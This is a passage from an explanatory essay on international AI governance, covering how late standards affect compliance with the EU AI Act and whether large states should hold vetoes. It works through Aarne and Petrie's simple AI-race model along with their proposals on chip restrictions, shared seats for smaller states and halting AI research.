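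A rejected draft leaves companies without a new international standard, which may suit those already using their own methods. Delays can also have legal consequences. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards that help companies show they comply with the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus says late standards were one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. A blocking minority did not necessarily cause the delay, since technical work can be slow without obstruction.

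The AI Act as passed in 2024 also let the Commission write common specifications, through an implementing act, if suitable standards did not arrive in time. Experts who blocked a standard because they thought it too strict could then face a specification from the Commission, and the committee of member states might be unable to stop it. Blocking a standard does not necessarily preserve the status quo when regulators have such a fallback.

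### Should large states have a veto?

The strongest practical case for giving large states a veto is that they might not join otherwise. Aarne and Petrie point out that states with a controlling share of the votes could pass rules that slow a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or threaten to pass such rules to force a leading AI state to share its technology. The leading state would have good reason to demand a veto before putting the necessary security processors in its chips.

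Their simple model of an AI race shows when such a concession could matter. It sets the value of cooperation at 1 and treats defeat by a rival and a shared catastrophe as worth 0. If winning the race is worth *W*, the chance of catastrophe is *d*, and a state's chance of winning if it leaves the agreement is *p*, the state prefers to cooperate when

*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a state should cooperate if its chance of winning is below 74%. A leading state with an 80% chance would value the race at 1.08, so it would stay out of an agreement unless the agreement were worth at least 8% more to it, and a veto might add enough value. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, that state would value the race at only 0.96 and would join without concessions.

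The calculation is crude, and the sizes of *W* and *d* are guesses. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI, which makes racing more tempting than the model implies. But the model is useful to negotiators because it helps them ask whether the leading state would really stay out without a veto, or is asking for one because it can.

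Vetoes could also improve compliance. A state that has agreed to every rule has less reason to evade them secretly than one that regularly loses votes. This matters for chips that enforce their own restrictions, because a state that learned to disable the restrictions could gain a long lead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Even a state with a veto over AI rules would need to be inspected, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites in 1987.

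Vetoes mostly disadvantage the states that lack them. A major power with a veto can block any restriction on its own models, while other states may have to obey rules they opposed. If a veto-holder's AI system endangers people in other countries, their governments cannot outvote that state. A supermajority rule would let them restrain a single powerful state, which Aarne and Petrie recognise as an advantage if states fear that one of them will gain too much power. States might accept the risk of being restrained more easily before anyone knows which of them will lead.

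Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share one approver's seat. They would have a veto as a group, but would need another vote to decide how to use it. If 50 states shared the seat and decided by simple majority, 26 could block a rule that the other 24 and every major power supported. The 24 would have no separate protection, and a large state would need to influence only enough members to change the majority.

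The danger of a deadlock depends on what happens by default. Aarne and Petrie think it could be reasonable to let any approver halt AI research, because a failure there might harm all humanity. They would separate research chips from chips that run approved models, so that an approver could block new research without shutting down hospitals and other essential services.
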